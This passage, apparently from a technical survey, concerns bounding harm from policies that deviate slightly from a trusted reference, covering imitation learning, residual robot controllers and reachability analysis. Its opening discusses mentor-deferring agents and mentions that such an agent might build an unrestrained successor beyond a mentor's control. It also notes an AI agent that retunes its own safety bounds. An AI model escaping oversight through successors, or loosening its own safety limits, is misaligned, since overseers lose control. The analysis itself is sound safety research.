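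They also prove that the chance of asking falls towards zero over time. Their proof bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, which can't exceed the number of steps anyway. But the bound depends so heavily on the settings that it comes to about 10^50 for this example, so it doesn't explain the good result in the simulation.

The guarantee also requires one of the imitator's models to match the demonstrator exactly, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a first step, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because every network in it might miss the same possibility.

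Even a perfect version would restrict what the system can achieve. In a forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another gave the example of curing malaria, a goal people would endorse but that might require steps they would never take. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method may sacrifice the best possible performance, but they expect it to allow somewhat better than human performance.

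Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to loosen this restriction by letting the agent maximise reward at almost every step. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that they could fall as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it could therefore lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted reward drops below a threshold.

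They prove that if L is large enough, the optimising part of the agent never causes an event with a short description before a mentor has caused it. This removes the opportunity that the theorem on unprecedented events relies on. However, each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L required, and their bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L, so covering events that take 20 more bits to describe would raise that bound about a millionfold. The agent also avoids beneficial new events as readily as harmful ones, and no computer can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

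## How a system's dynamics amplify or absorb small changes in action

For deterministic controllers, which are common in robotics, the per-step limit is usually a cap on how much each action can be corrected. Whether that cap limits harm depends on how the system responds to a small change in action. Some systems absorb the change within a few steps, while others amplify it into a large error.

### The error recursion

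Suppose an engineer runs a system twice from the same starting state, once under the reference policy and once with a capped correction added to each action. Let e(t) be the distance between the two states at step t. Over the next step, the correction pushes the second run away by at most some amount d. The reference policy and the physics also act on the distance that already exists, and multiply it by at most some factor L. Together,

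e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + d

The size of d is the cap times how much one unit of action changes the next state. L describes the closed loop under the reference policy, so the engineer can study L before training anything.

The two runs start together, so e(1) is at most d, e(2) is at most d + Ld, and so on. L multiplies each push once for every step that follows it:

e(T) ≤ d(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = d(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

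When L is exactly 1, the sum is simply Td. With d at 0.001, the bound behaves as follows:

| Amplification per step (L) | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | In longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.01 | never exceeds 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.1 | grows in proportion to T |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 138 | grows exponentially |

A ten-step test would hardly distinguish these systems. After 100 steps, the largest bound is almost 14,000 times the smallest.

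The cap d matters much less than L. With L at 1.1, a cap ten times smaller delays an error of a given size by only about 24 steps. To keep the bound at 0.1 after 100 steps, d would have to be about 0.0000007.

Early corrections also matter far more in an amplifying system. The first ten pushes account for 61% of the bound at step 100 when L is 1.1, but almost none of it when L is 0.9, where the last ten account for 65%.

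A value of L just below 1 still allows a lot of drift. When L is 0.99, the bound is 0.063 after 100 steps and eventually approaches 0.1, a hundred times d. A steady push in one direction can come close to that limit, whereas a push that changes sign at every step might move the state by only about 0.0005. The slightly low insulin doses in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation pushed steadily in one direction.

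### The same bound in continuous time

Physical systems change continuously, and Grönwall's inequality is the corresponding result. If the distance between two runs grows at a rate of at most λe + δ, where δ is the speed at which the correction pushes them apart, then

e(t) ≤ (δ/λ)(exp(λt) − 1)

When λ is positive, the bound grows exponentially. When λ is zero, the bound is δt, and when λ is negative, the distance never exceeds δ/|λ|. For a controller that acts every tenth of a second, an L of 1.1 corresponds to a λ of 0.95 per second, and an L of 0.9 corresponds to a λ of −1.05 per second.

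Textbooks often take λ to be the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the difference in two runs' velocities to the distance between them. This constant is never negative, so the bound grows even when the runs converge. For example, if a state decays at a rate equal to its own size, the distance between two runs shrinks as exp(−t), but the Lipschitz bound on that distance grows as exp(t).

Control theorists avoid this with the matrix measure, which keeps the sign. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) gives a version that is easy to compute. For each state variable, it adds the rate at which the variable affects itself to the absolute sizes of the other variables' effects on it. The largest total is λ. If each of two linked rooms loses heat at a rate of 2 per hour and gains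 it from the other at a rate of 1, then λ is −2 + 1 = −1, and any difference between two runs shrinks at a rate of at least 1 per hour. Rates of this kind also determine how quickly computed enclosures of all possible runs widen.

### When a per-step cap does bound the whole run

A closed loop is contracting if any two of its runs approach each other, so that L is below 1 or λ is negative. A per-step cap then limits the deviation over a run of any length, because the distance between the corrected and reference runs never exceeds d/(1 − L). If the reference policy always stays at least m away from the unsafe set, the corrected policy can't enter it as long as d/(1 − L) is less than m. For example, if L is 0.9 and m is 0.05, any d below 0.005 is safe.

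The argument extends to systems with random disturbances if two runs facing the same disturbances still approach each other. The probability of harm is then at most the probability that the system comes within d/(1 − L) of the unsafe set under the reference policy.

A system can be stable even if L is above 1. Suppose that each step halves two state variables and then adds twice the old value of the second to the first. If the distance between two states is the larger of the differences in the two variables, one step can multiply it by 2.5, so the simple recursion predicts exponential growth. But adding 0.001 to the second variable at every step shifts that variable by no more than 0.002 and the first by no more than 0.008.

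Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a definition that allows for such temporary growth. It requires the effect of an action change to be at most C times its size at first, and then to shrink by a factor ρ at every step. Their closed-loop version treats an action added to the policy's own as the input, which is exactly what a residual policy supplies. A residual capped at α therefore moves the state by at most

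Cα/(1 − ρ)

This result requires the cap to hold in every state, but only the reference policy's closed loop has to be stable. Simchowitz and colleagues have a comparable result for deviations that are small only in the states the reference policy visits, but it requires the new policy's closed loop to be stable, which is harder to establish in advance. Imitation learning limits deviation only in those visited states, and its errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

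Input-to-state stability is a weaker condition than contraction. It requires the state to stay within a bounded distance of a target when disturbances are bounded, and the effect of the starting state to die away, but it does not require two runs to approach each other. Engineers usually prove it with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and that the controller lowers everywhere else.

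Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees*, give such a proof for a controller that minimises a quadratic cost. Their Lyapunov function is the total future cost. If state errors and control effort have equal weight, this function decreases whenever the state's distance from the target is more than about 1.4 times the size of the largest disturbance. The disturbance in their equations represents a faulty motor, but a capped residual enters in the same place. The proof assumes the controller can apply unlimited force, which no real motor can provide.

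Safety does not always require stability in every direction. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tracks only a barrier, a number that is positive while a robot is safe and negative once it breaks a constraint such as a minimum distance. The safety rule lets the barrier fall no faster than α times its current value. When a network breaks this rule by a small amount, the effect on the barrier is multiplied by 1 − αΔt at each later step of length Δt, so only sustained large errors take the robot far past the limit. With α at 1 per second and steps of a tenth of a second, a robot that always approaches 1 cm per second faster than the rule allows would pass the minimum distance by at most 1 cm.

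### A controller that runs out of force

Real controllers often absorb disturbances in one region and amplify them in another. Consider the system

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

Without control, x grows by 20% per step. The reference controller applies u = −0.4x, but its motor cannot exceed ±1. While x is within 2.5 of zero, the controller makes x shrink by 20% per step. Further out, the controller is saturated: it already applies its full force, so the distance between two nearby runs grows by 20% per step.

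With a residual of size at most 0.05 added at each step, a run that starts within 0.25 of zero stays within 0.25, because 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25. This holds for any number of steps and any pattern of residuals within that limit.

If a run starts at 4.9, the reference controller moves the state to 1.2 × 4.9 − 1 = 4.88. The gap below 5 grows by 20% at each step, so the state falls to 2.34 after 18 steps and soon approaches zero. A constant residual of +0.05 weakens the control from −1 to −0.95, so the first step leads to 4.93 instead. The state reaches about 10.5 after 20 steps and about 1,370 after 50. A negative residual could not have helped, because the motor was already at its limit.

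The difference comes from how much pull the reference controller has to spare:

| State | Reference's pull towards zero per step | Size of a 0.05 residual relative to that pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 250% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 4.9 | 0.02 | 250% |

The residual can exceed the controller's inward pull at both 0.1 and 4.9. Near zero this is harmless, because the pull gets stronger as the state moves outwards and matches the residual at 0.25. Near the edge the pull weakens with distance, so once the residual exceeds it, the state keeps moving outwards.

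The residual shrinks the range of starting points with guaranteed recovery from 5 on either side of zero to 4.75. If runs started at random between −5 and 5, the reference controller would recover from all of them, but the constant residual of +0.05 would make 2.5% diverge. An engineer who tested only starting points within 4 of zero would see no failures.

A single value of L describes this system badly. Its largest value is 1.2, which gives a bound of about 21 million after 100 steps, even for a run that starts at zero and stays within 0.25 of it. An engineer could use 0.8 for that run, but only after showing that the run never leaves the region where 0.8 applies.

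Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, state a condition that covers such cases. Throughout some region, the residual must preserve a fixed fraction of the reference's decrease in the Lyapunov function, and no step may take the system outside that region, which makes the region an invariant set. They also switch the residual off close to the target, where the reference has little pull. In the example above, switching it off within 0.5 of zero would leave at least half the pull everywhere from 0.5 to 4.5. They enforce the condition with a projection method during training, although for a neural network they can check it only on a sample of scenarios.

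### Residual policy learning

Adding a learned correction to a fixed controller goes back to feedback error learning in 1988, according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026). Two groups combined it with deep reinforcement learning at about the same time in 2018.

In *Residual Policy Learning* (2018), Silver, Allen and colleagues write the new policy as π(s) + f(s), where π is the existing controller and f is a neural network. The network's last layer starts at zero, so the new policy initially matches the controller exactly. The controller can be any program, since only the network needs to learn. In one simulated task, a controller designed for ordinary friction pushed a block off a slippery table, and after a million steps of training the residual had learned to prevent this. They didn't rely on the correction being small, and if the original controller was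 poor, they treated its actions as "hints" for exploration.

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) trained a real arm to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. When the standing blocks were misaligned, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts and the residual policy in 15. When they were aligned, both succeeded every time. Johannink and colleagues note that a well-designed controller makes the arm's own motion stable if the learned part is ignored. But a safety argument has to include the learned part, and the arm might knock over the blocks even if its own motion is stable.

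Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) rely on an explicit cap in *Policy Decorator*. They pass the network's output through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, then multiply it by a constant α. They usually set α close to the size of the actions in the demonstrations and adjust it slightly. If α is too small, the final policy may perform worse, and if it is too large, training takes longer. For pushing a chair, values from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually reached similar success rates. For stacking cubes, the range was 0.03 to 0.1.

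This procedure chooses the cap that makes learning work, without measuring L or the distance to an unsafe state. Yuan and colleagues say that constraining the residual keeps the new trajectory close to the original, which is reasonable to expect in a contracting system, but the cap alone does not guarantee it. One of their tasks is to insert a peg into a hole with 3 mm of clearance, where a small correction can decide whether the attempt succeeds, and a bad correction of the same size could make a successful attempt fail.

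### Deriving the cap from stability

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, calculate the cap from input-to-state stability instead. Their reference controller steers a six-joint arm and estimates outside forces, and the residual adds torque to cancel what the estimate misses. The Lyapunov function is again a cost still to come. The controller lowers it by at least c times the square of the tracking error at each step, while an uncancelled torque raises it by at most γ times the size of the torque. The residual may therefore use a torque of up to

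(c/γ)(error² − r²)

where r is the radius within which the arm should settle. Inside that radius the residual must be zero. If the torque that the reference controller leaves uncancelled is also small enough, the error shrinks towards r whatever the network does.

The resulting cap was too strict to be useful. At a typical error of 0.1, the formula allowed about 0.04 newton-metres, while the torques to be cancelled were on the order of 1 newton-metre. Kim and colleagues therefore multiplied the cap by 3.5 and added a ceiling of 3 newton-metres. By their formula, this raises the guaranteed radius from 0.05 to about 0.79. The original guarantee also assumed that the reference controller leaves at most about 0.012 newton-metres uncancelled. They estimated c and γ from the 10th and 90th percentiles of simulated steps, so some steps were worse than the proof assumes.

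A cap that grows with the error makes sense only where the controller's pull also grows with the error. In the saturation example, such a cap would allow the largest residual near 4.9, where the controller has almost no spare capacity to correct it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is local. They assume that a suitable region exists because computing one for their arm is intractable.

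In simulation, the relaxed cap did better than guaranteed. Kim and colleagues replaced the trained network with one that always pushed as hard as possible in the direction of the disturbance. This strongly amplified the reference controller's error without the cap, but the error stayed within the theoretical bound when the cap was on. Training without the cap also collapsed and took tens of iterations to recover. On a real arm tracing circles against artificial disturbances, the trained residual reduced the average error from 25.7 mm to 18.5 mm.

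### Residuals on large robot models

By 2025, developers were using residuals to improve large networks trained on human demonstrations. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a residual directly on a humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. The robot's success rate at picking up a woolly ball and placing it in a container rose from 14% to 64% after 134 attempts, which took about 15 minutes of robot time. Its success rate at passing a package between its hands rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts.

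Ankile and colleagues describe the frozen network as an "implicit safety constraint", because policies trained without a frozen network became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. They also used force sensors in the wrists to trigger safety limits, and separate software to prevent the robot from colliding with itself. They report success rates but no rate of safety violations, so we can't tell from their results how much of the protection came from the residual's small size.

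Several projects in 2026 also restrict when or where the residual acts. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh and Tokekar, 2026) uses occasional human corrections to learn when to activate a residual. On three precision tasks with a real robot, average success rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. *FAWAM* (2026), which adds force sensing to a robot model, reports that activating the residual too readily lowered success at peeling a cucumber and wiping a vase, possibly because it disturbed movements that were already good. Activating it too rarely also hurt performance.

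*Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) also changes the dynamics. Its residual shifts only the target position of a compliant controller, which gives way on contact instead of pushing harder. Training also penalises contact forces above a limit set below the force at which the robot stops itself.

The cap can still depend on task performance. In *SUN* (2026), an AI agent retunes the residual's bounds between training runs. It is told to tighten them if success collapses, and to consider loosening them if success stays low while rewards are flat. The agent would not necessarily tighten the bounds for a policy that succeeds often but sometimes hits something.

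A robot's movements can also differ from its commands, so a cap on the commands does not cap the movements. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) measured this difference for vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and instructions into actions. The difference averaged 32.9% of the command's size on one real arm and 35.0% on another. The reference policy has such errors too, but an engineer who estimates L from simulated movements that match the commands exactly may get the wrong value.

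### Measured failures

Published safety rates for residual policies are scarce. *ViTaR* (2026) compares its method, which uses touch sensing to choose corrections, with a bounded residual trained by standard reinforcement learning on a frozen vision-language-action model. Even with explicit safety limits, that residual had an unsafe rate of 0.31 and an average success rate of 32.0%. We would need the frozen model's own unsafe rate under the same conditions to attribute the unsafe behavior to the residual. ViTaR's method performed better overall with the same frozen model and safety limits, so the bound on the correction did not determine how well the robot behaved.

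A residual can also make a robot safer. In *Residual MPC* (2025), a legged robot's knees collided during a fast turn under its original controller, and adding the residual prevented this. The residual also raised the robot's top forward speed by about 78%. On terrain with pronounced steps, however, the robot's feet occasionally caught.

Success rates are a poor substitute for such measurements. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks simulated robot runs against safety rules, found violations even in runs that completed the task. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones. In one of its simulators, runs with at least one collision or contact violation averaged 3.1 to 4.5 of them, because a robot that had broken the rule once tended to break it again.

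## Compounding error in imitation learning

Developers train many robot controllers and language models by imitation. In the simplest method, behavior cloning, they record an expert's states and actions, then train a policy to choose the same actions in the same states. The expert is the reference policy, and the per-step deviation is the error the imitator still makes after training.

A test on held-out recordings measures per-step deviation in states the expert visited, but harm happens in the states the imitator visits, which can be very different after a single mistake.

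### A path beside a cliff

Suppose a robot walks 1,000 steps along the edge of a cliff. The expert never steps off, but the imitator steps off with probability 0.0001 at each step. After a fall, the robot stays at the bottom and receives a penalty of 1 per step.

The chance that the robot has fallen by step t is 1 − 0.9999^t. Adding this up over 1,000 steps gives an expected cost of about 48. Only 9.5% of runs include a fall, but in those runs the robot spends about 500 steps at the bottom on average.

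Now suppose the path crosses a field, and the robot steps back onto the path immediately after every mistake. Each mistake has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. A test on the expert's recordings would show the same error rate in both places.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's expected total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Here ε is the imitator's error rate, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs, and each step costs between 0 and 1.

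- As in the earlier argument about total variation, the imitator stays in the expert's states until its first mistake, so the chance of a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the error rates, Tε.
- Before the first mistake, the imitator's costs equal the expert's. Afterwards, each step can cost at most 1 more.
- The expected extra cost of each step is therefore at most Tε, and there are T steps.

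This gives

extra cost ≤ T²ε

For the cliff, the limit is 100, about twice the true cost. The robot would reach that limit exactly if it made all its mistakes on the first step. With an error rate of 10% on that step and zero afterwards, the average would still be 0.0001, but 10% of runs would spend all 1,000 steps at the bottom.

One factor of T comes from the chance that a run goes wrong at all, and the other from the errors that can then keep accumulating until the run ends.

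Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. By his formula, a per-step error rate of 0.0001 leads to about 47 wrong items in a sequence of 1,000, even though a second error can cancel the first.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

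A mistake can last because recovery is impossible or because the training data doesn't show how to recover. At the bottom of the cliff, even the expert couldn't get back to the path. In the field, the expert could easily get back, but the recordings contain no examples of walking on grass, so an imitator trained on them might wander off and do as badly as the one that fell.

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, addresses the second problem:

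1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run that policy, perhaps letting the expert choose some of the actions, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

The guarantee uses the error rate in the learner's own states, ε′. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

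extra cost ≤ uTε′

In the field, u is 1 and the limit is 0.1. On the cliff, u can be as large as 1,000, which raises the limit to 100 again. Asking the expert what to do after a fall doesn't help if the expert can't recover either.

DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Its final error rate may also be higher than the error rate on the original recordings, because the policy has to copy the expert in more kinds of state. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Collecting the data also requires running an unfinished policy near the cliff.

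### When the horizon drops out

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that ordinary behavior cloning can do much better than the quadratic limit suggests. Its bound uses the probability q that the imitator disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward for a run always lies between 0 and R, the imitator's expected loss of reward is at most Rq.

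The developer can measure q on either policy's states, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. In the cliff example, q is 0.095. The limit is 0.095 if only the fall counts as harm (R = 1), and 95 if every step at the bottom adds 1 unit of harm (R = 1,000).

The horizon T still affects q, which grows with T when the per-step error rate is fixed. But the developer's data limits q directly. A policy that disagrees with the expert in 1% of runs should conflict with about 100 of 10,000 recordings, however long they are, so training can reject it.

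The method that achieves this is the log-loss. For each recording, it adds up the negative log-probabilities that the imitator gives to the expert's actions. Minimising it selects the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error with the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over complete runs, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they never overlap. With N candidate policies and n recordings, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

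loss of reward ≤ 4R · (squared Hellinger distance) ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and a total reward between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.015 with 99% confidence. This limit is the same whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

This depends on several conditions:

- **The expert is one of the candidates.** If even the best candidate has an error rate of ε per step, the loss can again grow as RTε.
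- **R does not grow with the horizon.** If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows linearly, which is still better than quadratically.
- **The policy shares its parameters across steps.** If it has separate parameters for every step, ln N grows with T.
- **The expert is deterministic.** For an expert who varies their choices, the general guarantee shrinks with √n instead of n, so halving the limit takes about four times as many recordings.

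When the policy shares parameters across steps, no method that queries the expert can improve on this guarantee in general. DAgger can still help in some cases. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but correcting a mistake on the second step is easy, so a learner that can ask for corrections needs far less data.

Part of the advantage of log-loss comes from summing over steps instead of averaging. If training misses the best possible summed log-loss by a small amount, the loss of reward rises by about R times that amount. The same shortfall in the average share of wrong actions can raise the loss of reward by T times as much, since most long runs can contain a mistake even when the average is small.

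Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate a simulated walking robot and an Atari player. After the researchers rescaled the rewards to the same total, the imitators lost no more reward over 500 steps than over 50. A small transformer that had to close brackets in the right order did get worse as the sequences got longer, which the researchers attribute to the expert itself becoming more complex. They also gave each imitator the same architecture as its expert to ensure that it could represent the expert, but a developer training a model to imitate people can't ensure this.

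### What this means for text models

Training a language model to predict the next token is behavior cloning with log-loss. Two of the conditions are easy to meet because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position and many tasks have a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer.

Foster and colleagues' result is evidence against the view, suggested by Yann LeCun and other researchers, that accumulating errors are a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. Foster and colleagues expect the observed error growth to come from difficulty learning the distribution of text, for example because of the architecture or the training process.

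The guarantee requires the squared Hellinger distance for the whole response to be small, so it does not show that a small error per token is harmless. If the squared distance is 0.001 at each of 10,000 independent tokens, it is 1.99 for the whole response, almost the maximum of 2.

The guarantee is also weak against rare harms. In the example with a million candidates, reducing the limit from 0.015 to one in a million would take about 150 million recordings, even with a deterministic expert. People write different text in the same context, so the slower √n guarantee applies to models that imitate them.

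### Continuous actions and two indistinguishable systems

Robots' actions are usually continuous quantities such as forces or positions, and an imitator almost never reproduces these exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which an imitator can learn the expert's action to within 1/n from n samples but still disagrees with the expert with probability 1. Ross and Bagnell's error rate is therefore 1, and their bound of T² is useless.

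Measuring the size of the action error avoids this problem, but the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even if the system is stable on its own and also stable under the expert's control. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings. With one choice of its parameter, they behave as follows when nobody acts:

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's response to x |
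|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.2x + 0.3y | −0.3x + 0.6y | adds −1.2x to the next x and 0.3x to the next y |
| System B | −0.95x + 0.3y | 0.6y | adds 0.95x to the next x |

Both systems settle to zero without control. Both experts add −0.3y to the next x, which cancels the effect of y. The relevant recordings all start with x at zero, and x stays there, so they show the −0.3y response but never how the expert responds to x.

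An imitator that copies the −0.3y response must also respond when x is slightly off zero. Suppose it adds ax. Each step then multiplies x by 1.2 + a in system A and by −0.95 + a in system B. To make x shrink, a must be below −0.2 in system A and above −0.05 in system B, so no value works for both. The best compromise is −0.125, which makes x grow by 7.5% per step in either system, so an error of 0.0001 becomes 0.14 after 100 steps.

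Doing nothing would be stable but would not imitate the expert. In system A, y's effect on x normally brings x back, and copying the expert removes that effect.

Simchowitz and colleagues create the first small error by starting half of the runs in a different region, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the imitator can only approximate. The expert's first action there brings x exactly to zero, but the imitator's leaves it slightly off zero.

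The theorem covers smooth, nonlinear versions of these systems. In the worst case, the imitator's extra cost is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. For T = 200 steps, 1.05^T is about 17,000. The result holds for any training method that uses only recorded data, including offline reinforcement learning with access to the reward.

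However, this result applies only to simple policies, meaning those that depend on the current state alone, respond smoothly to it, and add only noise that doesn't depend on the state. A policy that alternated between the two experts' responses to x would bring x to zero within two steps in either system. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, the worst case grows as 2^T whatever the policy.

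### Diffusion policies and action chunks

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several imitators on a system of this kind and measured how far x drifted from zero. Plain behavior cloning drifted badly, and the drift got worse during training even as the error on held-out recordings fell. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, drifted less. The best learned policies used action chunking, choosing several actions at once and carrying them out without checking the state in between. With chunks of eight actions, the error did not grow exponentially.

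Random actions and no action at all caused more drift than the learned policies at first, but eventually caused less than any of them because the system is stable on its own. Drift does not measure whether a policy does what the expert does, so the comparison shows only that the learned policies' own reactions made the drift grow.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why chunking helps. Suppose a system shrinks its state by 10% per step, but the imitator wrongly adds 20% of the state. If the imitator reacts at every step, the state grows by 10% per step and more than doubles in eight steps.

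Now suppose the imitator plans a chunk of actions by predicting that they will halve the state at each step. The planned actions quickly shrink, and the system's own stability then reduces the state. After a chunk of eight actions, the state is at 64% of its starting value. A chunk needs at least four actions to shrink the state.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the policy carries out long enough chunks of actions, the squared deviation over the whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, regardless of the horizon. This guarantee does not hold if the policy plans several actions but replans after the first one. In a simulated tool-hanging task, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved success.

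They also warn that chunking requires a system that is stable without the policy's feedback. Robot arms often meet this condition when the policy chooses target positions and a separate fast controller moves the arm to them.

### Recordings that cover nearby states

More varied recordings would also solve the problem. If some had started with x slightly off zero, they would have shown whether the expert responds with −1.2x or 0.95x.

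Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version for recordings whose states are well spread, meaning roughly that they have a smooth probability density over a region instead of lying on a line. If the expert's closed loop is stable and the expert and cloned policies are both smooth, the performance gap between them grows only linearly with the horizon for a given total error, even if the system is unstable without control.

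Developers can create some of this variety by adding noise to the expert's actions. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the action the robot carries out while recording the one the expert intended, and keeping some runs without noise. Unlike DAgger, this needs only one round of data collection. In a simulated running task, it did about as well as more complicated methods that collect data over several rounds.

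### Why the results are consistent

The results start from different measures of error, so the table adds up the error over a whole run and shows how much extra cost each unit of it can cause.

| Result | Measure of error | Main conditions | Extra cost per unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Wrong actions in the expert's states | Each step costs at most 1 | At most T |
| Ross and colleagues | Wrong actions in the learner's states | One mistake costs at most u if the expert takes over | At most u |
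| Foster and colleagues | Squared Hellinger distance between complete runs | Deterministic expert, total reward between 0 and R | At most 4R |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, simple policies | Size of action errors in the expert's states | Stable system that the learner doesn't know | Can grow as 1.05^T, up to a ceiling |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, well-spread data | Size of action errors in the expert's states | Stable closed loop under the expert | At most a constant times T |
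| Zhang and colleagues | Squared size of action errors in the expert's states | Stable system, long enough chunks | At most a constant, for squared deviations |

The first three results depend on the imitator often matching the expert exactly. A language model can do this because it chooses from a finite list of tokens, and an exact match leaves no error for the system to amplify. With continuous actions, the results still hold, but the error is so large that they guarantee nothing. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can grow exponentially.

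Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its loss did not grow over 500 steps. This doesn't contradict the exponential result, which concerns the worst case. But the horizon-free theorem doesn't explain the lack of growth, because an imitator that almost never matches a deterministic expert's actions exactly is at the maximum Hellinger distance from that expert.

### Fine-tuning from a reference that can answer anywhere

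A developer who fine-tunes a known reference policy can compute what the reference would do in any state, including states that only the new policy reaches. When the policy imitates a person instead, DAgger requires a human expert to label those states, whereas here the developer only has to run the reference network once more. A KL penalty computed on the new policy's own responses already uses the reference's outputs in this way.

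The limit uTε′ therefore applies to fine-tuning, with ε′ as the average total variation between the new policy and the reference in the states the new policy visits. The developer still needs to know u, the harm from one bad action if the reference takes over afterwards. This may be low for a chatbot that makes a small factual error, but as high as in the cliff example for an agent that deletes a database. The reference might also respond badly in unfamiliar states, as Mixtral did when it continued the teacher's silence.

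Foster and colleagues' statistical guarantee does not apply to a fine-tuned policy, because it concerns mistakes that remain when data is limited, whereas a fine-tuned policy deviates because deviating earns reward. Their inequalities relating reward to Hellinger distance still apply, since they hold however the new policy was produced. One of them implies that a divergence budget of B nats keeps the probability of harm below 2h_ref + B. This bound is looser than the two-outcome limit but easy to calculate.

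The developer can avoid the problem of the two indistinguishable systems by querying the reference with x slightly off zero. But the problem can return if the developer limits deviation only in states the reference visits. Suppose the reference is system A's expert, starting with x at zero, and training adds a residual of 1.1x. The residual is zero in every state the reference visits, so a test in those states finds no deviation, but any small disturbance to x would grow by 10% per step. Capping the residual's magnitude at 0.05 in every state would stop that growth at 0.05, because the reference cancels x at each step and leaves only the residual.

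## Computing every state a controller can reach

In the last example, one line was enough to show that a cap on the residual would stop the error from growing, but few controllers allow such a short argument. When the controller is a neural network and the system has several state variables, engineers can instead use forward reachability analysis, which computes, for each time, a set containing every state the system could occupy. If these sets never overlap the unsafe set, no run can cause harm within the horizon, including untested runs.

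Computing the exact reachable set is rarely possible. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) point out in *ReachNN* that the problem is undecidable for most nonlinear systems, so no algorithm can settle every case. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state but may also include states the controller can't reach.

### From one enclosure to the next

Most tools repeat the same cycle at every control step:

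1. Enclose the current states in a simple set, such as a box that gives a lower and an upper limit for each state variable.
2. Bound the outputs that the network could give for any state in the set.
3. Push the states and outputs through the equations of motion to the next control step. For a system that moves continuously, this produces a chain of sets that also covers the time in between, so a brief collision can't slip through.
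4. Enclose the result in a new simple set and return to step 2.

The earlier example of a motor with limited force shows how this can go wrong. The system was x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). The reference controller applied −0.4x up to a limit of ±1, and the residual was at most 0.05. A run that started within 0.25 of zero stayed within that range.

If x lies between −0.25 and 0.25, the controller's output lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and 1.2x lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Adding these limits to the residual's gives a new range for x of ±0.45. Repeating the calculation gives ±0.77, ±1.28, ±2.10, ±3.41 and ±5.14. After six steps the computed range includes states beyond 5, from which the controller cannot recover, although no run has left ±0.25.

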